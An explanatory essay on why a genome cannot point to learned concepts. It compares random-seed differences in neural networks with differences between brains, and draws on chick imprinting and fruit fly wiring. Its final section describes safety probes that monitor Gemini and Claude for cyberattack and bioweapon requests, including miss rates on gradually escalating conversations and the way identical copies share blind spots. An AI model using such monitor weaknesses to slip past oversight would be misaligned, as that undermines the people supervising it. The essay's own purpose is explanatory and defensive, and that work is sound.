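# Where the comparison between random seeds and individual brains breaks down

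## Why a genome cannot point to a learned concept, and how seeds came into the argument

Researchers in neuroscience and in AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, compare random seeds to individual brains. If engineers train the same neural network twice and change only the random numbers it starts from, the two versions usually perform about equally well but store what they have learned in different places. Two people who both know what a tree is differ in much the same way. The analogy bears on an old question about instinct. A genome cannot list the neurons that will one day stand for "death" in a particular person, so it apparently cannot wire an inborn fear to the idea of death. AI designers who want a machine to care about something it has yet to learn seem to face the same problem.

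### Weights, activations, seeds and probes

A neural network turns an input, such as a picture or a sentence, into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its weights are the numbers that training adjusts. Together with the architecture (the plan of layers and connections), they determine what the network computes. Its activations are the numbers it computes along the way for one particular input. The activations in one layer can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with one dimension per activation, and 4,096 dimensions is common in mid-sized language models. The seed is the number that sets the random starting weights and often the order of the training data.

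A learned concept is anything that a brain or network comes to represent through experience rather than by design, such as "tree" or "honesty". Its location is the group of neurons, or the direction in activation space, that represents it in one particular brain or network. Detecting a concept requires a readout, which is a circuit or formula that takes internal activity as input and indicates whether the concept is present. For AI systems, the usual readout is a probe, a small classifier trained on activations. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply each activation by a fixed number and add up the results. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) describes them as needing little compute to train and run, and as widely used for detecting harmful requests.

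Suppose two networks have only two activations each. Network A stores "tree" along the direction (1,0), so a picture of a tree raises the first activation by 1 and doesn't change the second. Network B recognises trees just as well but stores the concept along (0,1). A readout along (1,0) returns the value of the first activation, so for a tree it gives 1 in network A and 0 in network B. If network B also uses its first activation for another concept, such as "river", the readout would give a false positive for trees whenever there is a river. Rotating the readout by a quarter turn would fix it, but only someone who had looked inside B would know to do that.

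In a space of thousands of dimensions, a readout pointing in a random direction is almost as bad as one at that right angle. The readout picks up a share of the signal equal to the cosine of the angle between it and the concept's direction. If one direction is fixed and the other is random, by symmetry we can treat the fixed one as the first axis, so the cosine is the first coordinate of a random arrow of length 1. The squares of the arrow's 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each square averages 1/4,096 and a typical coordinate has a size of 1/64, or about 0.016. The coordinates closely follow a bell curve, so their average absolute value is √(2/π), roughly 0.8, times the typical size. That gives √(2/(π × 4,096)), or about 0.012. On average, the readout recovers a little over one percent of the signal, with the wrong sign half the time, mixed in with everything else the network is representing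 at that moment.

Small networks trained from different seeds do seem to differ by something like a random rotation. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) compared nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with about 70 million weights, each trained from its own seed. For pairs of versions, McCann found the single rotation that best maps one set of activations onto the other, and statistical tests could not distinguish these rotations from random ones. McCann also took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into separate features and rebuilds them, and moved it from one version to another. From the middle layers onward, it did worse than guessing the average activation. Applying one rotation brought it back to explaining 85 to 99 percent of the variation. However, individual features still fired in only loosely similar patterns, and models with more than ten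 billion weights remain untested.

Image networks behave similarly. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, trained ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, from three seeds and checked whether a given activation near the output, such as the tenth, responds to the same pictures in every version. Agreement averaged 0.003, where 1 is perfect. They then used half of the test pictures to find the rotation that best lined up the versions, and agreement on the other half rose to 0.813. The network's predictions depend on those activations only through the last layer of weights, so rotating the activations and adjusting those weights to match leaves the predictions nearly unchanged. Nothing in training therefore ties a feature to the tenth activation.

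A few individual neurons have counterparts in networks trained from other seeds. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five seeds of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that 1 to 5 percent consistently respond to the same inputs. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) puts the share at nearly 6 percent late in training. Even these neurons have no fixed position across networks, so the method searches the entire other network for each match.

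### Turner's argument

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, set out the argument about the genome in 2022. He begins with a designer who wants an AI that values trees. The designer can't simply write a formula that looks up the number of trees in the AI's learned picture of the world, because the formula has to be written before training, when that picture does not exist yet. Nobody can say in advance which circuits will represent "tree" or how they will encode it.

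Turner then compares the genome to the designer. A person's picture of the world is probably in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the cortex probably starts out with random connections. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person. Turner argues that the genome therefore cannot specify a circuit that fires only when someone is thinking about death. The same would hold for circuits that detect thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner, or money already spent on a failing project.

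The senses are an exception. The genome determines the position of the cells that carry signals out of the retina, so an inborn circuit can attach to them, and Turner has no objection to a hardwired detector for cute faces. Turner also accepts that genes influence what people fear and love, but argues that they don't specify it directly. Nearly everyone's visual cortex develops edge detectors, for instance, but on Turner's account learning reliably produces them without the genome spelling them out. Human values would likewise come from fairly simple inborn machinery (reward circuits, learning rules, the rough layout of the brain) acting on experience.

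Turner puts the logic as a trilemma, of which at least one statement must be true:

- AI designers can overcome the problem of locating learned concepts, and the genome did overcome it.
- The genome overcame it in some way that AI designers cannot copy.
- The genome cannot directly address the vast majority of interesting mental events.

Turner argues for the last of these. If this is true, people come to care about their families without any lookup of the concept "family", and AI training might produce something similar. Turner revised the probability that the genome does access several interesting mental events from 4 percent to 8 and then down to 3, in response to conversations and older criticism of the idea of instinct.

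Concepts might still settle in predictable places relative to one another. If edge detectors form in the primary visual cortex, shape detectors a reliable step further on, and the concept of a person further still, an inborn circuit could find that concept by its relative address. Turner's counterexample is people born blind, who care about other people even though their brains develop very different functional areas. Their concept of a person presumably lies elsewhere relative to other concepts, so the circuit would miss it. Either the circuit contributes little to their concern for others or, as Turner thinks, it does not exist. A critic replied that a different physical layout need not disturb the concept or whatever process checks for it. Such a circuit might also help sighted people while something else does the same job in blind people. So the example is strong evidence against a relative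 address being the main source of concern for others, but weaker evidence against it playing any part.

Another objection is that the genome might not need addresses. It could carry a rough template of a few examples and, once the brain has formed, pick out the neurons that respond to them most strongly. Turner accepted that this is possible in principle but thought that such schemes mostly fail when tried. An AI designer does something similar when training a probe on labelled examples, but can use far more examples than a genome could hold.

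The argument combines two claims, that a trained network is hard to scan for a concept and that nobody can write the readout before training. Turner's summary relies on the difficulty of scanning, while the tree example depends on timing. The seed experiments support the claim about timing quite directly. The difficulty of scanning depends on the tools available and can change from year to year. McCann's rotations show that timing can be an obstacle even when scanning is not very hard. A feature reader from one seed was useless in another, but a single batch of activations from the finished network was enough to correct most of the error. Timing alone prevents a genome from pointing to a learned concept, because the genome is complete before any learning starts, whereas a designer can inspect the network after training.

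### Byrnes's two-part brain

Turner's premise that the cortex starts out random is open to dispute. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, defends a version of it in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), which proposes that more than 90 percent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, "learns from scratch". This means that the outputs of these regions are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Byrnes does not consider these regions a blank slate, because the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as the speed of learning are all innate and may be complicated, but he holds that their content is missing at birth.

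Byrnes calls this larger part the Learning Subsystem. The remainder, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem, which holds the inborn reactions and sends the reward and error signals that shape what the larger part learns. *Two subsystems* (2026), the next instalment in Byrnes's series, illustrates the division with a mouse that runs when a dark blob expands in the upper part of its view, which often means a bird is diving. The mouse's visual cortex may well learn to recognise such blobs, but the genome contains no information about which neurons will do so, so it cannot connect them to the circuit for running. Byrnes argues that this is why mammals have a second visual processor in the brainstem, the superior colliculus, whose wiring is innate. On this view, the Steering Subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts such as debt, popularity or soy sauce.

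Byrnes calls the resulting puzzle the symbol grounding problem. People react to insults and compliments, so something has to connect learned concepts to inborn reactions. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* (2025) rejects the answer that the genome simply wires the right neurons to the right circuit, because that answer doesn't explain how the genome could pick them. Byrnes's preprint *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) describes a person's understanding of the world as a large data structure without labels. It sketches a solution in which crude innate detectors teach learned predictors, much as a chick comes to follow its mother. Byrnes also compares evolution to a programmer who wants an AI to try to cure Alzheimer's disease. The programmer has to refer to a concept somewhere in what the AI will learn, and evolution faced the same difficulty with the concept of having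 many descendants.

The adult human cerebellum has about 50 billion granule cells, small neurons that mix incoming signals. One independent bit of wiring information per cell would take up about six gigabytes, but the human genome holds less than one. This is evidence against the genome specifying each connection individually, but not against innate order in general, because a compact rule could still lay out a regular pattern. More direct evidence comes from genetically identical fruit flies, which differ in the wiring of their Kenyon cells, neurons in a learning centre of the fly brain.

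Byrnes acknowledges that evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker would probably reject the picture, because they hold that the cortex contains innate modules for particular tasks. A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory far from validated in its details, but cites a 2023 study of mice that found a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where the theory predicts the most innate machinery. Turner's conclusion doesn't require Byrnes's full theory, only that the particular concepts in question have no predictable location.

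### The comparison, term by term

Byrnes tells readers from machine learning to think of the cortex as a deep network with random starting weights. The other terms correspond as follows.

| Brain | Neural network | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Training code | Architecture, learning rule and what counts as success |
| Chance in early wiring (the brain's "seed") | Seed | Starting connections |
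| Experience | Training data | Material for the concepts |
| Adult brain | Trained network | Concepts, each at some location |
| Inborn circuit that detects a concept | Readout written before training | Report that the concept is present |

Researchers were comparing networks trained from different random seeds before anyone used seeds to talk about genomes. *Convergent Learning* (2015) examined whether networks with different starting weights learn the same features or merely perform alike, and looked for ways to pair up their units. *A neural network walks into a lab* (2020) suggested modelling individual differences between people by training several networks that differ in their starting weights, training examples, architecture or training objective. Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, varied only the starting weights and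 likened each network to an individual brain.

Mehrer and colleagues trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their starting weights, and all ten scored between 84.4 and 85.9 percent. They then measured how similar each network's responses to 1,000 test pictures were to one another. Rotating a network's activation space leaves this measure largely unchanged, so it picks up differences beyond where the representations sit in that space. Agreement between networks was high in the first layer and fell with depth, to 44 percent of shared variance in the last. Seeds therefore change how individual pictures are arranged relative to one another, as well as where that arrangement sits. When the researchers compared only the average response to each category, agreement in the last layer was 88 percent, which means that "cat" stood in about the same relation to "dog" and "truck" in every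 network.

This lends some support to the idea of relative addresses, at least among networks that share an architecture and a set of data. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) proves a stronger result for a special case. Two networks that solve the same task with the smallest possible weights must represent the same things as similar, even though their individual neurons respond differently. This fails when training starts from large random weights. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports that the large-scale internal structure of four language models was strikingly similar across seeds, apart from some details of how it developed. But a map of how concepts relate to each other can't be used to locate any of them until something fixes the map's orientation.

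Brains may have such an anchor in the senses. In one of McCann's experiments, an anchor allowed a direction found in one network to work in others. McCann trained five tiny networks to track nested brackets and gave them all the same frozen input and output layers. The shared output layer held the direction for nesting depth in place, and that direction could steer the other networks about as well as the one it came from. Another direction, which belonged mostly to the inner layers, lowered the other networks' accuracy by about 18 points at a strength that had no effect in its own network. Retinal cells are like the shared layers in this respect, and the concept of death is presumably more like the inner ones.

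The comparison is also uneven because two people differ in their genes and experiences, while two seeds can share the training code and every training example. Genetically identical flies are a closer match for a pair of seeds than any two people are, since even identical twins lead separate lives. If anything, this strengthens the case against concepts having fixed locations, because random differences in starting weights are enough to move a concept even without differences in genes or upbringing. Mehrer and colleagues found that changing the seed altered their networks about as much as training them on an entirely different set of pictures from the same categories.

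### The four parts of the genome's constraint

An inborn readout has to satisfy four requirements. A genome must satisfy all four at once, but an AI designer may have to satisfy only some of them, so each requirement should be considered separately.

The genome must specify the readout before learning. It is complete at conception, years before a child has any concept of death, and nothing the brain later learns can be added to the genome.

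It must also work across individuals, although an instinct can persist under natural selection even if it fails in a minority of people. The maker of a powerful AI system may want greater reliability.

The third requirement is that nobody can correct the readout by inspecting the individual. Nobody finds the neurons for "mother" in each infant's brain and connects them to the right circuit. The proposal to search by example is meant to get round this by building the inspection into the brain, and Byrnes's learned predictors would serve a similar purpose.

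Finally, the readout must keep working as learning continues. A person's concepts keep changing for decades after an inborn circuit is in place. Byrnes raises the same worry about a future AI that learns as it runs, and asks whether its makers would have to keep pausing it to analyse it again. The problem already appears within a single training run. McCann compared two checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia-70m run. A sparse autoencoder that explained 91 percent of the variation at one checkpoint did worse than guessing the average at the other, and applying a rotation raised that to 73 percent. By McCann's measure, this rotation was about half as large as the one between two seeds.

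## How a chick comes to follow its mother

In filial imprinting, a young animal learns to recognise one individual, usually its mother, and to stay close to her. A chick's genome is set before any learning takes place and contains no description of the particular hen that will raise it, yet within days of hatching the chick follows that hen and avoids strangers. The zoologist Konrad Lorenz made the process famous with incubator-hatched goslings, which attached themselves to the first moving thing they saw. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) identifies this as Lorenz, or more precisely his boots.

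A gosling that follows boots can't be relying on an inborn picture of a goose. The usual explanation involves two processes. An innate detector draws the young bird towards anything with a few simple features of a living animal. While the bird is nearby, a separate system learns the details of whatever is there, and the bird comes to follow it.

### What chicks prefer before they have seen anything

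*Mechanisms of Avian Imprinting* (Bolhuis, 1991) describes experiments on chicks that hatched in darkness. About a day later, some saw a rotating stuffed hen (a jungle fowl, the wild relative of the domestic chicken), some saw a rotating red box, and others saw only white light. Either 2 or 24 hours after this training, the chicks chose between the hen and the box. Their choices depended partly on what they had seen. But the preference for the hen was stronger at 24 hours in all three groups, including the chicks that had seen only light, and the differences between the groups stayed about the same. The effects of learning and of an inborn preference therefore seem to add together.

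The inborn preference doesn't require practice at seeing, but it needs a trigger. Chicks left undisturbed in a dark incubator didn't show it, but chicks that spent two hours in a running wheel, also in the dark, showed it by the next day.

To find out which features mattered, two of the researchers damaged the stuffed hen in stages. Chicks preferred an intact hen only when the alternative had no recognisable hen features left, such as a box covered in small scraps of hen skin. They did not prefer the intact hen to a head and neck alone, a stuffed duck, or even a stuffed polecat, which is a predator.

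Chicks are similarly unselective about movement. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, filmed a walking hen and reduced its movement to 13 points of light. They tested each of 765 chicks once, for six minutes, in a runway with a different animation at each end. The chicks spent more time near the walking hen than near the same dots turning as a rigid object or moving at random. But they showed no preference for the hen over a walking cat, or over a version with every dot shifted so that it wasn't recognisable as any known animal.

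Such a crude detector works because, where chicks normally hatch, the nearest thing with a head, a neck and an animal's way of moving is nearly always the mother. The genome therefore doesn't need to specify anything more exact.

The detector doesn't have to be reliable in every chick either. Versace, Fracasso and colleagues (2017), in *Newborn chicks show inherited variability in early social predispositions for hen-like stimuli*, note that average preferences for a stuffed hen over a scrambled one ranged from 59 to 73 percent in earlier studies, and that some chicks preferred the scrambled one. They tested 91 chicks from three breeds that had lived apart for at least 18 years. For the first five minutes the chicks preferred the hen, with no clear difference between breeds. Two of the breeds then explored the scrambled hen more, while the third kept its original preference. The farm had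 raised all three the same way, so the difference is probably inherited. Even a weak bias can be useful if it keeps most chicks near the right object long enough to learn about it.

The detector's location in the brain is less clear. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* favours a route from the retina to the tectum, the bird's version of the superior colliculus, because forebrain damage that disrupts learning has never removed the inborn preference. But *Face processing in animal models* describes neurons in the nidopallium, a forebrain region often compared to the human prefrontal cortex, that respond most strongly to upright face-like patterns in chicks that have never seen a face. This finding is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's division between an innate brainstem and a forebrain that learns from scratch, although the forebrain neurons might inherit their selectivity from the tectum. Kobylkov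 and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, acknowledge that influential studies of monkeys suggest instead that face-selective areas develop only in animals that have seen faces. Wherever the detector is, it takes its input from the eyes, so it falls under the exception Turner makes for the senses.

### The time window and the learned mother

The learning system is most receptive soon after hatching. Jaynes's *Imprinting* tested this in the 1950s with a green cardboard cube that moved irregularly around an alley. Each chick spent half an hour with the cube and counted as imprinted if it stayed within a foot of it for at least 60 of the last 300 seconds. Five of the six chicks that first met the cube one to six hours after hatching imprinted on it, compared with none of the eight that first met it at 54 to 60 hours.

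The groups were small, and a chick could learn without showing it. Of 17 chicks that had ignored the cube on their second or third day, 9 followed it ten days later. None of the 14 chicks that first saw the cube at that later age followed it. Jaynes also got a few chicks to follow the cube at five or six days old by leaving them with it for several hours, so the window was less strict than these results suggest.

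Thyroid hormone helps to set when a chick can imprint. According to *Temporal hampering of thyroid hormone synthesis just before hatching*, the window lasts from about the first to the third day and opens when the hormone flows rapidly into the brain. Chicks aged four to six days usually can't imprint, but *Suppressive Modulation of the Chick Forebrain Network for Imprinting by Thyroid Hormone* reports that they can within about half an hour of being injected with the hormone. Imprinting itself also helps to close the window. Bolhuis points out that a chick avoids unfamiliar objects once it has an attachment, which leaves it few chances to form another.

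Imprinting depends on a small forebrain region called the IMM (the intermediate and medial mesopallium). *Filial Imprinting* (McCabe, 2026) reviews the evidence that this region stores information about the object a chick imprints on. Fifteen minutes with a rotating red box or blue cylinder can produce a preference that lasts at least two days, and a little over three hours with a stuffed hen allows a chick to tell it from another hen with similar plumage. Chicks that lose the IMM on both sides before training don't imprint. In one experiment, researchers stimulated the IMM with electrical pulses at either 1.5 or 4.5 per second, and the chicks later approached a light flashing at the rate they had received. Stimulating two of the brain's visual areas instead didn't have this effect.

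Damage to the IMM leaves the inborn preference for a hen intact, so the detector and the learned representation are separate systems. Control passes gradually from the first to the second. In *The power of innate*, Cherepov, Tiunova and Anokhin (2022) trained chicks on either a stuffed hen or a red box for three 40-minute sessions. Ten minutes later, the box group was more attached to its object than the hen group was, but this difference had disappeared by the next day. The chicks then saw the other object for 40 minutes. A day later, chicks that had started with the hen still made 67 percent of their wheel turns towards it, while chicks that had started with the box made 48 percent towards the box, which is no preference. The innate bias therefore still influences the chick after it has learned an object, and helps correct some early mistakes.

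A simple learning rule can connect a readout to the neurons that represent a chick's mother without specifying in advance which neurons those are. Suppose that chick A's brain represents its mother as activity (1,0) in two neurons and chick B's as (0,1), like the two networks that stored "tree" in different places. Each chick has a readout with two connections, which both start at zero. Whenever the innate detector fires, each connection grows by the activity of the neuron it comes from. After one sighting of the mother, the same inherited rule produces connections of (1,0) in chick A and (0,1) in chick B, so each readout gives 1 for that chick's own mother. If a boot sets off the detector instead, the rule will connect the readout to the neurons that represent the boot.

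McCabe describes recordings in which the number of IMM neurons responding to the training object rose, fell, and then rose again to about three times its original level a day after training began. This doesn't fit a simple model in which connections within a group of neurons steadily strengthen. Sleep also affects imprinting. Chicks that could rest between 5 and 11 hours after the start of training later directed 85 percent of their approaches towards the training object, compared with 56 percent for chicks that researchers disturbed during those hours and allowed to rest afterwards. Within a day, the right side of the IMM can also help establish a second memory store elsewhere in the brain, which supports recognition even if the IMM is gone. The genome can determine where the IMM forms and how it learns, but the neurons that carry the memory change even within one chick.

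### Random wiring in the fruit fly

The fruit fly has a similar arrangement for smells, and its wiring is easier to trace. *Presynaptic developmental plasticity allows robust sparse wiring of the Drosophila mushroom body* explains that a fly's smell receptors feed into 54 channels, from which about 150 neurons carry signals to the lateral horn and the mushroom body. The lateral horn's wiring is similar from fly to fly and probably underlies innate reactions to smells. The mushroom body is the learning centre and contains about 2,000 Kenyon cells on each side of the brain.

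Each Kenyon cell receives input from an average of six to eight of these neurons. *Shedding Light on Inter-Individual Variability of Olfactory Circuits in Drosophila* reports that most Kenyon cells take a random combination of channels, and that a small, genetically labelled group of them responded differently to the same odours in different flies. Matches between flies would be rare because there are about 177 million ways to choose 7 channels out of 54. If every combination were equally likely, the chance that any of 2,000 cells in a second fly exactly matched a particular cell in the first would be about 1 in 90,000.

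The wiring is only partly random. *Drosophila olfaction* notes that inputs carrying food smells connect to the same Kenyon cells more often than they would by chance. Kenyon cells that handle vision also sample their inputs at random, but from a restricted set. *Diversity of visual inputs to Kenyon cells of the Drosophila mushroom body* found that only 469 of 7,851 candidate visual neurons provide direct or indirect input to the main group of these cells. Genes seem to limit which inputs are available, while the combinations of those inputs are largely random.

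The Kenyon cells connect to a much smaller number of output neurons, some of which promote approach and others avoidance. Innate signals then train these connections. Dopamine neurons with genetically determined positions carry signals for rewards such as sugar and punishments such as electric shock. If a fly gets a shock while smelling something, dopamine weakens the connections from the active Kenyon cells to output neurons that promote approach, and the fly later avoids that smell. The genome has to specify where the shock signal goes and what it does to active connections, but not which Kenyon cells represent the smell.

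If this is right, an artificial pattern should work as well as a real smell. Warth Pérez Arias, Frosch and colleagues found that flies can learn from arbitrary patterns of activity in the input neurons (*Stochastic and Arbitrarily Generated Input Patterns to the Mushroom Bodies*, 2020).

Some activity downstream of random wiring is still predictable. *Multiple network properties overcome random connectivity to enable stereotypic sensory responses* (Mittal, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) reports that output neurons respond similarly in different flies even without learning, because each one combines signals from many Kenyon cells. A fixed readout can therefore get some information from a randomly wired layer by adding up its activity. But the total loses most of the detail about which cells were active, which the fly needs to learn that one smell is dangerous and a similar one is not.

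### Cannell, Turner and Kulveit

In a long dispute in the comments on Turner's 2022 post, Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, argues that mechanisms like these overcome the problem Turner described. He says evolution had to solve it repeatedly because learned circuits are useless unless they work with innate ones. In the solution he calls proxy matching, the genome builds a simple circuit whose activity coincides with the intended learned concept during an early stage of development. The learned circuit trains on this stand-in and gradually replaces it. The stand-in can be much simpler than the concept that eventually forms because it only has to pick out the right target from the alternatives at that stage.

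Cannell applies the idea well beyond imprinting. Sexual attraction might begin with crude innate detectors for faces and body shapes, and fear of death with reactions to loud noises, sudden movements and heights. In jealousy, attraction might first direct attention to a particular person, and other circuits might then respond to signs, such as smiles and eye contact, that this person is interested in someone else. Cannell also cites characteristic mistakes as evidence: chicks imprint on humans, people get angry at objects, and relatives who grow up apart may lack the usual sexual aversion to each other. Cannell claims only that proxy matching is reasonably reliable when early surroundings are normal.

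Turner doesn't dispute that imprinting happens. When another commenter raised it, he replied that all the imprinting examples depend on things the senses detect directly, so those things were never inaccessible. He could not think of a stand-in for a concept such as "someone is cheating me" that would be tied to it reliably enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as access. The chick's genome never locates the representation of the mother, which supports Turner's narrower claim. But the chick ends up with a learned representation that controls an innate behaviour, and Cannell is right that simple cues were enough to connect the two. The connection is also more than a reward for being near the mother. Bolhuis describes chicks with IMM damage that could not imprint but still learned a task whose reward was seeing the imprinting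 object. An object can therefore be rewarding even when the chick lacks the learned recognition that normally guides following.

It is less clear how far the method extends to abstract concepts. McCabe describes ducklings that imprinted on a pair of objects with either the same shape or different shapes. They later preferred new pairs with the familiar relation, so they had learned something more abstract than the appearance of particular objects. This seems to support Cannell, but the experimenters had chosen whether the relation was "same" or "different", and the ducklings learned either one. The result shows that a crude cue can lead to an abstract preference, but not that a genome can specify a particular abstract concept. To do that, the genome would need a cue that coincides with that concept and rarely with anything else. Such cues are plausible for a mother or a mate. Cannell's account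 of jealousy is a reasonable guess about how they could be chained together, but imprinting experiments don't test it.

Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objects that Turner starts from the wrong place. Evolution had produced complex systems for regulating the body long before the cortex existed, and even organisms without a nervous system seek food and avoid danger. According to Kulveit, evolution connected the newer brain areas to these older systems through interoception, the sense of the body's internal state. The newer areas learn partly by predicting hunger, fear and other bodily signals, so their concepts are tied to those signals as they form. For example, Kulveit says, thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon triggers the body's older fear response. Turner agreed that the post should have discussed these older systems, but asked what evidence shows that they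 give the genome access to abstract concepts.

The general principle is credible because, in the fly, signals about sugar and shock can attach to almost any pattern in the mushroom body. But the weapon example supports a more limited conclusion than Kulveit draws from it. The older circuit receives a signal that something is dangerous, and it can use that signal without being able to distinguish a weapon from a cliff. This may be enough to produce fear, but it would be less useful to a designer who wanted an inborn rule specifically about weapons.

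### How genes and innate signals act after birth

Genes remain active throughout life and respond to experience. Cherepov and colleagues found that a single 40-minute imprinting session raised the activity of c-fos, a gene that active neurons switch on, in every brain area they measured.

Genes can also control when a preference appears. In *Resurgence of an Inborn Attraction for Animate Objects via Thyroid Hormone T3*, Lorenzi, Lemaire and colleagues (2021) showed chicks two moving red discs, one of which visibly changed speed, as a living thing might. Chicks preferred this disc on their first day but not on their third. A drug that prevents the body from activating thyroid hormone removed the preference on the first day. An injection of the active hormone restored it on the third, but only in females, and this result is harder to interpret because females injected without the hormone preferred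 the constant-speed disc. In humans, genes influence when puberty begins, a decade or so after birth, and its hormones change what a person finds attractive and rewarding.

Innate signals can train learned readouts, which Byrnes calls thought assessors, for even longer. Each assessor predicts a particular innate signal, such as the taste of food, from activity in the learned part of the brain. Its output travels along a genetically specified path to the hypothalamus and brainstem, where innate circuits can use it. When the food arrives, or fails to arrive, these regions send back a correction. This happens at every meal, so the assessor can keep up as the person's concepts change, much as engineers can refit a probe while a model is training.

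In Byrnes's sketch of imprinting, a "mommy" assessor trains between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, whenever the tectum detects something suitable. After that it never changes, so it has no such lifelong correction. Byrnes describes this as speculation, and experiments suggest that chicks' preferences can change later. Bolhuis cites chicks that came to prefer a coloured ball after living with it for three days, then reversed their preference after three days with a ball of another colour.

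A reader of Byrnes's series objected that a frozen assessor will gradually become less accurate if the learned part of the brain keeps changing. Byrnes agreed that this was possible and considered letting the assessor retrain on its own confident judgements. That might keep it responding to the mother, but it might also drift until it responded to noise, because no independent signal would correct it. Byrnes suggested that an adolescent goose might instead switch to another mechanism, such as a preference for very familiar geese.

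The genome can therefore time learning and supply corrections for decades, but it can't detect what an individual brain has learned. A gene in an IMM neuron can respond to hormones and to the neuron's own activity, but not to whether that activity represents a hen or a cardboard cube. Jaynes could see that a chick was following the wrong thing and take the cube away, whereas the chick's own learning system relies only on innate cues, which the cube has already satisfied.

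## One probe for every copy of a deployed model

Each chick has to connect its own readout to its own memory of its mother, even if its siblings already recognise the same hen. Copies of a deployed AI model don't have to repeat any learning, because the developer loads the same trained weights onto every machine. The machines handle different conversations, but a given input produces the same activations on each of them, apart from tiny rounding differences.

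In the earlier example, networks A and B stored "tree" along different directions. A thousand copies of network A would all store it along (1,0), because copying the trained weights doesn't involve a new seed. An engineer who finds the direction in one copy therefore knows it for all of them.

A probe for a deployed model avoids all four parts of the genome's constraint. The engineer trains it after the model has finished learning, and it has to work with only one set of weights. Inspecting one copy is as good as inspecting them all, and if the weights stay fixed, the probe doesn't have to keep working after further learning.

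### Google DeepMind's probe for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, tested on Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is difficult because many legitimate requests, such as a programmer's request for a security review, look similar. Language models divide text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and compute a set of activations for each token at every layer. The probes use the activations from a layer halfway through the model.

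The simplest design multiplies each token's activations by fixed numbers to get a score, then averages the scores over the whole prompt. This works badly when the prompt is very long. If 10 consecutive tokens in a million-token prompt each score 10 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.0001, which looks harmless.

The design the researchers chose for further tests passes each token's activations through a small neural network. It then calculates a weighted average score for every run of ten tokens, with weights that depend on the activations, and keeps the highest average. In the example, the highest would be 10. The probe could therefore handle long prompts even though its training data contained only short ones. Training the researchers' probes on long prompts as well would have cost about 22 times as much.

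The training set had only 3,175 examples: 1,928 short harmful requests, 1,206 ordinary prompts and 41 longer conversations that became harmful. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 seeds and kept the version that did best on separate validation data. The seeds changed only the probe, so all 100 versions used the same Gemini activations. Choosing the best version instead of a typical one lowered the error by 0.8 percentage points on average, while switching from the simplest design to the best one lowered it by almost 4.

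Because Gemini's weights were fixed, the team could save its activations to disk and reuse them for each new probe. An automated search tried about 2,500 designs.

| Classifier | Overall weighted error | False alarms on ordinary short prompts | Missed harmful requests, short prompts | Missed harmful requests, long prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to judge the prompt | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
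| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Simple averaging probe | 6.18% | 1.1% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

The overall error counts a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as heavily as a missed harmful request, because nearly all real traffic is harmless. By this measure, asking Gemini itself was slightly more accurate than using the selected probe, but the probe cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. The probe missed 26 percent of the conversations that became harmful gradually, while Gemini missed 14 percent. The researchers also used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain 8 percent to Gemini. This combination had a lower error than either method alone, although the margins of uncertainty were wide.

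Google DeepMind drew on these findings when it deployed probes in public versions of Gemini, but Kramár and colleagues don't say that the deployed probe is the one they tested.

Identical copies also share their probe's mistakes, so if the probe misses a prompt on one machine, it will miss it on all of them. The chicks' inborn preference for hens varied from bird to bird, so a situation that misled one chick might not mislead its siblings. A company with identical copies lacks that protection, but it can correct the mistake everywhere by distributing one new probe.

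### Anthropic's probes for Claude

Anthropic at first used separate language models to screen conversations with its Claude models for dangerous requests. Using Claude 3.5 Haiku to check the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, raised the cost of running Sonnet by about a quarter. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues investigated whether the screening could instead use activations that the main model already computes. They trained linear probes on about 70,000 artificial prompts, half of which were requests for information about building biological weapons.

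One of the probes keeps a running score, which after each token becomes the average of that token's score and the previous running score. The prompt's score is the highest value the running score reaches. If four tokens score 0, 1, 1 and 0, the running score goes from 0 to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.375, so the prompt gets 0.75. If only one token had scored 1 and the rest 0, the prompt would have gotten 0.5. The probe did about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the main model, and it added almost no computation.

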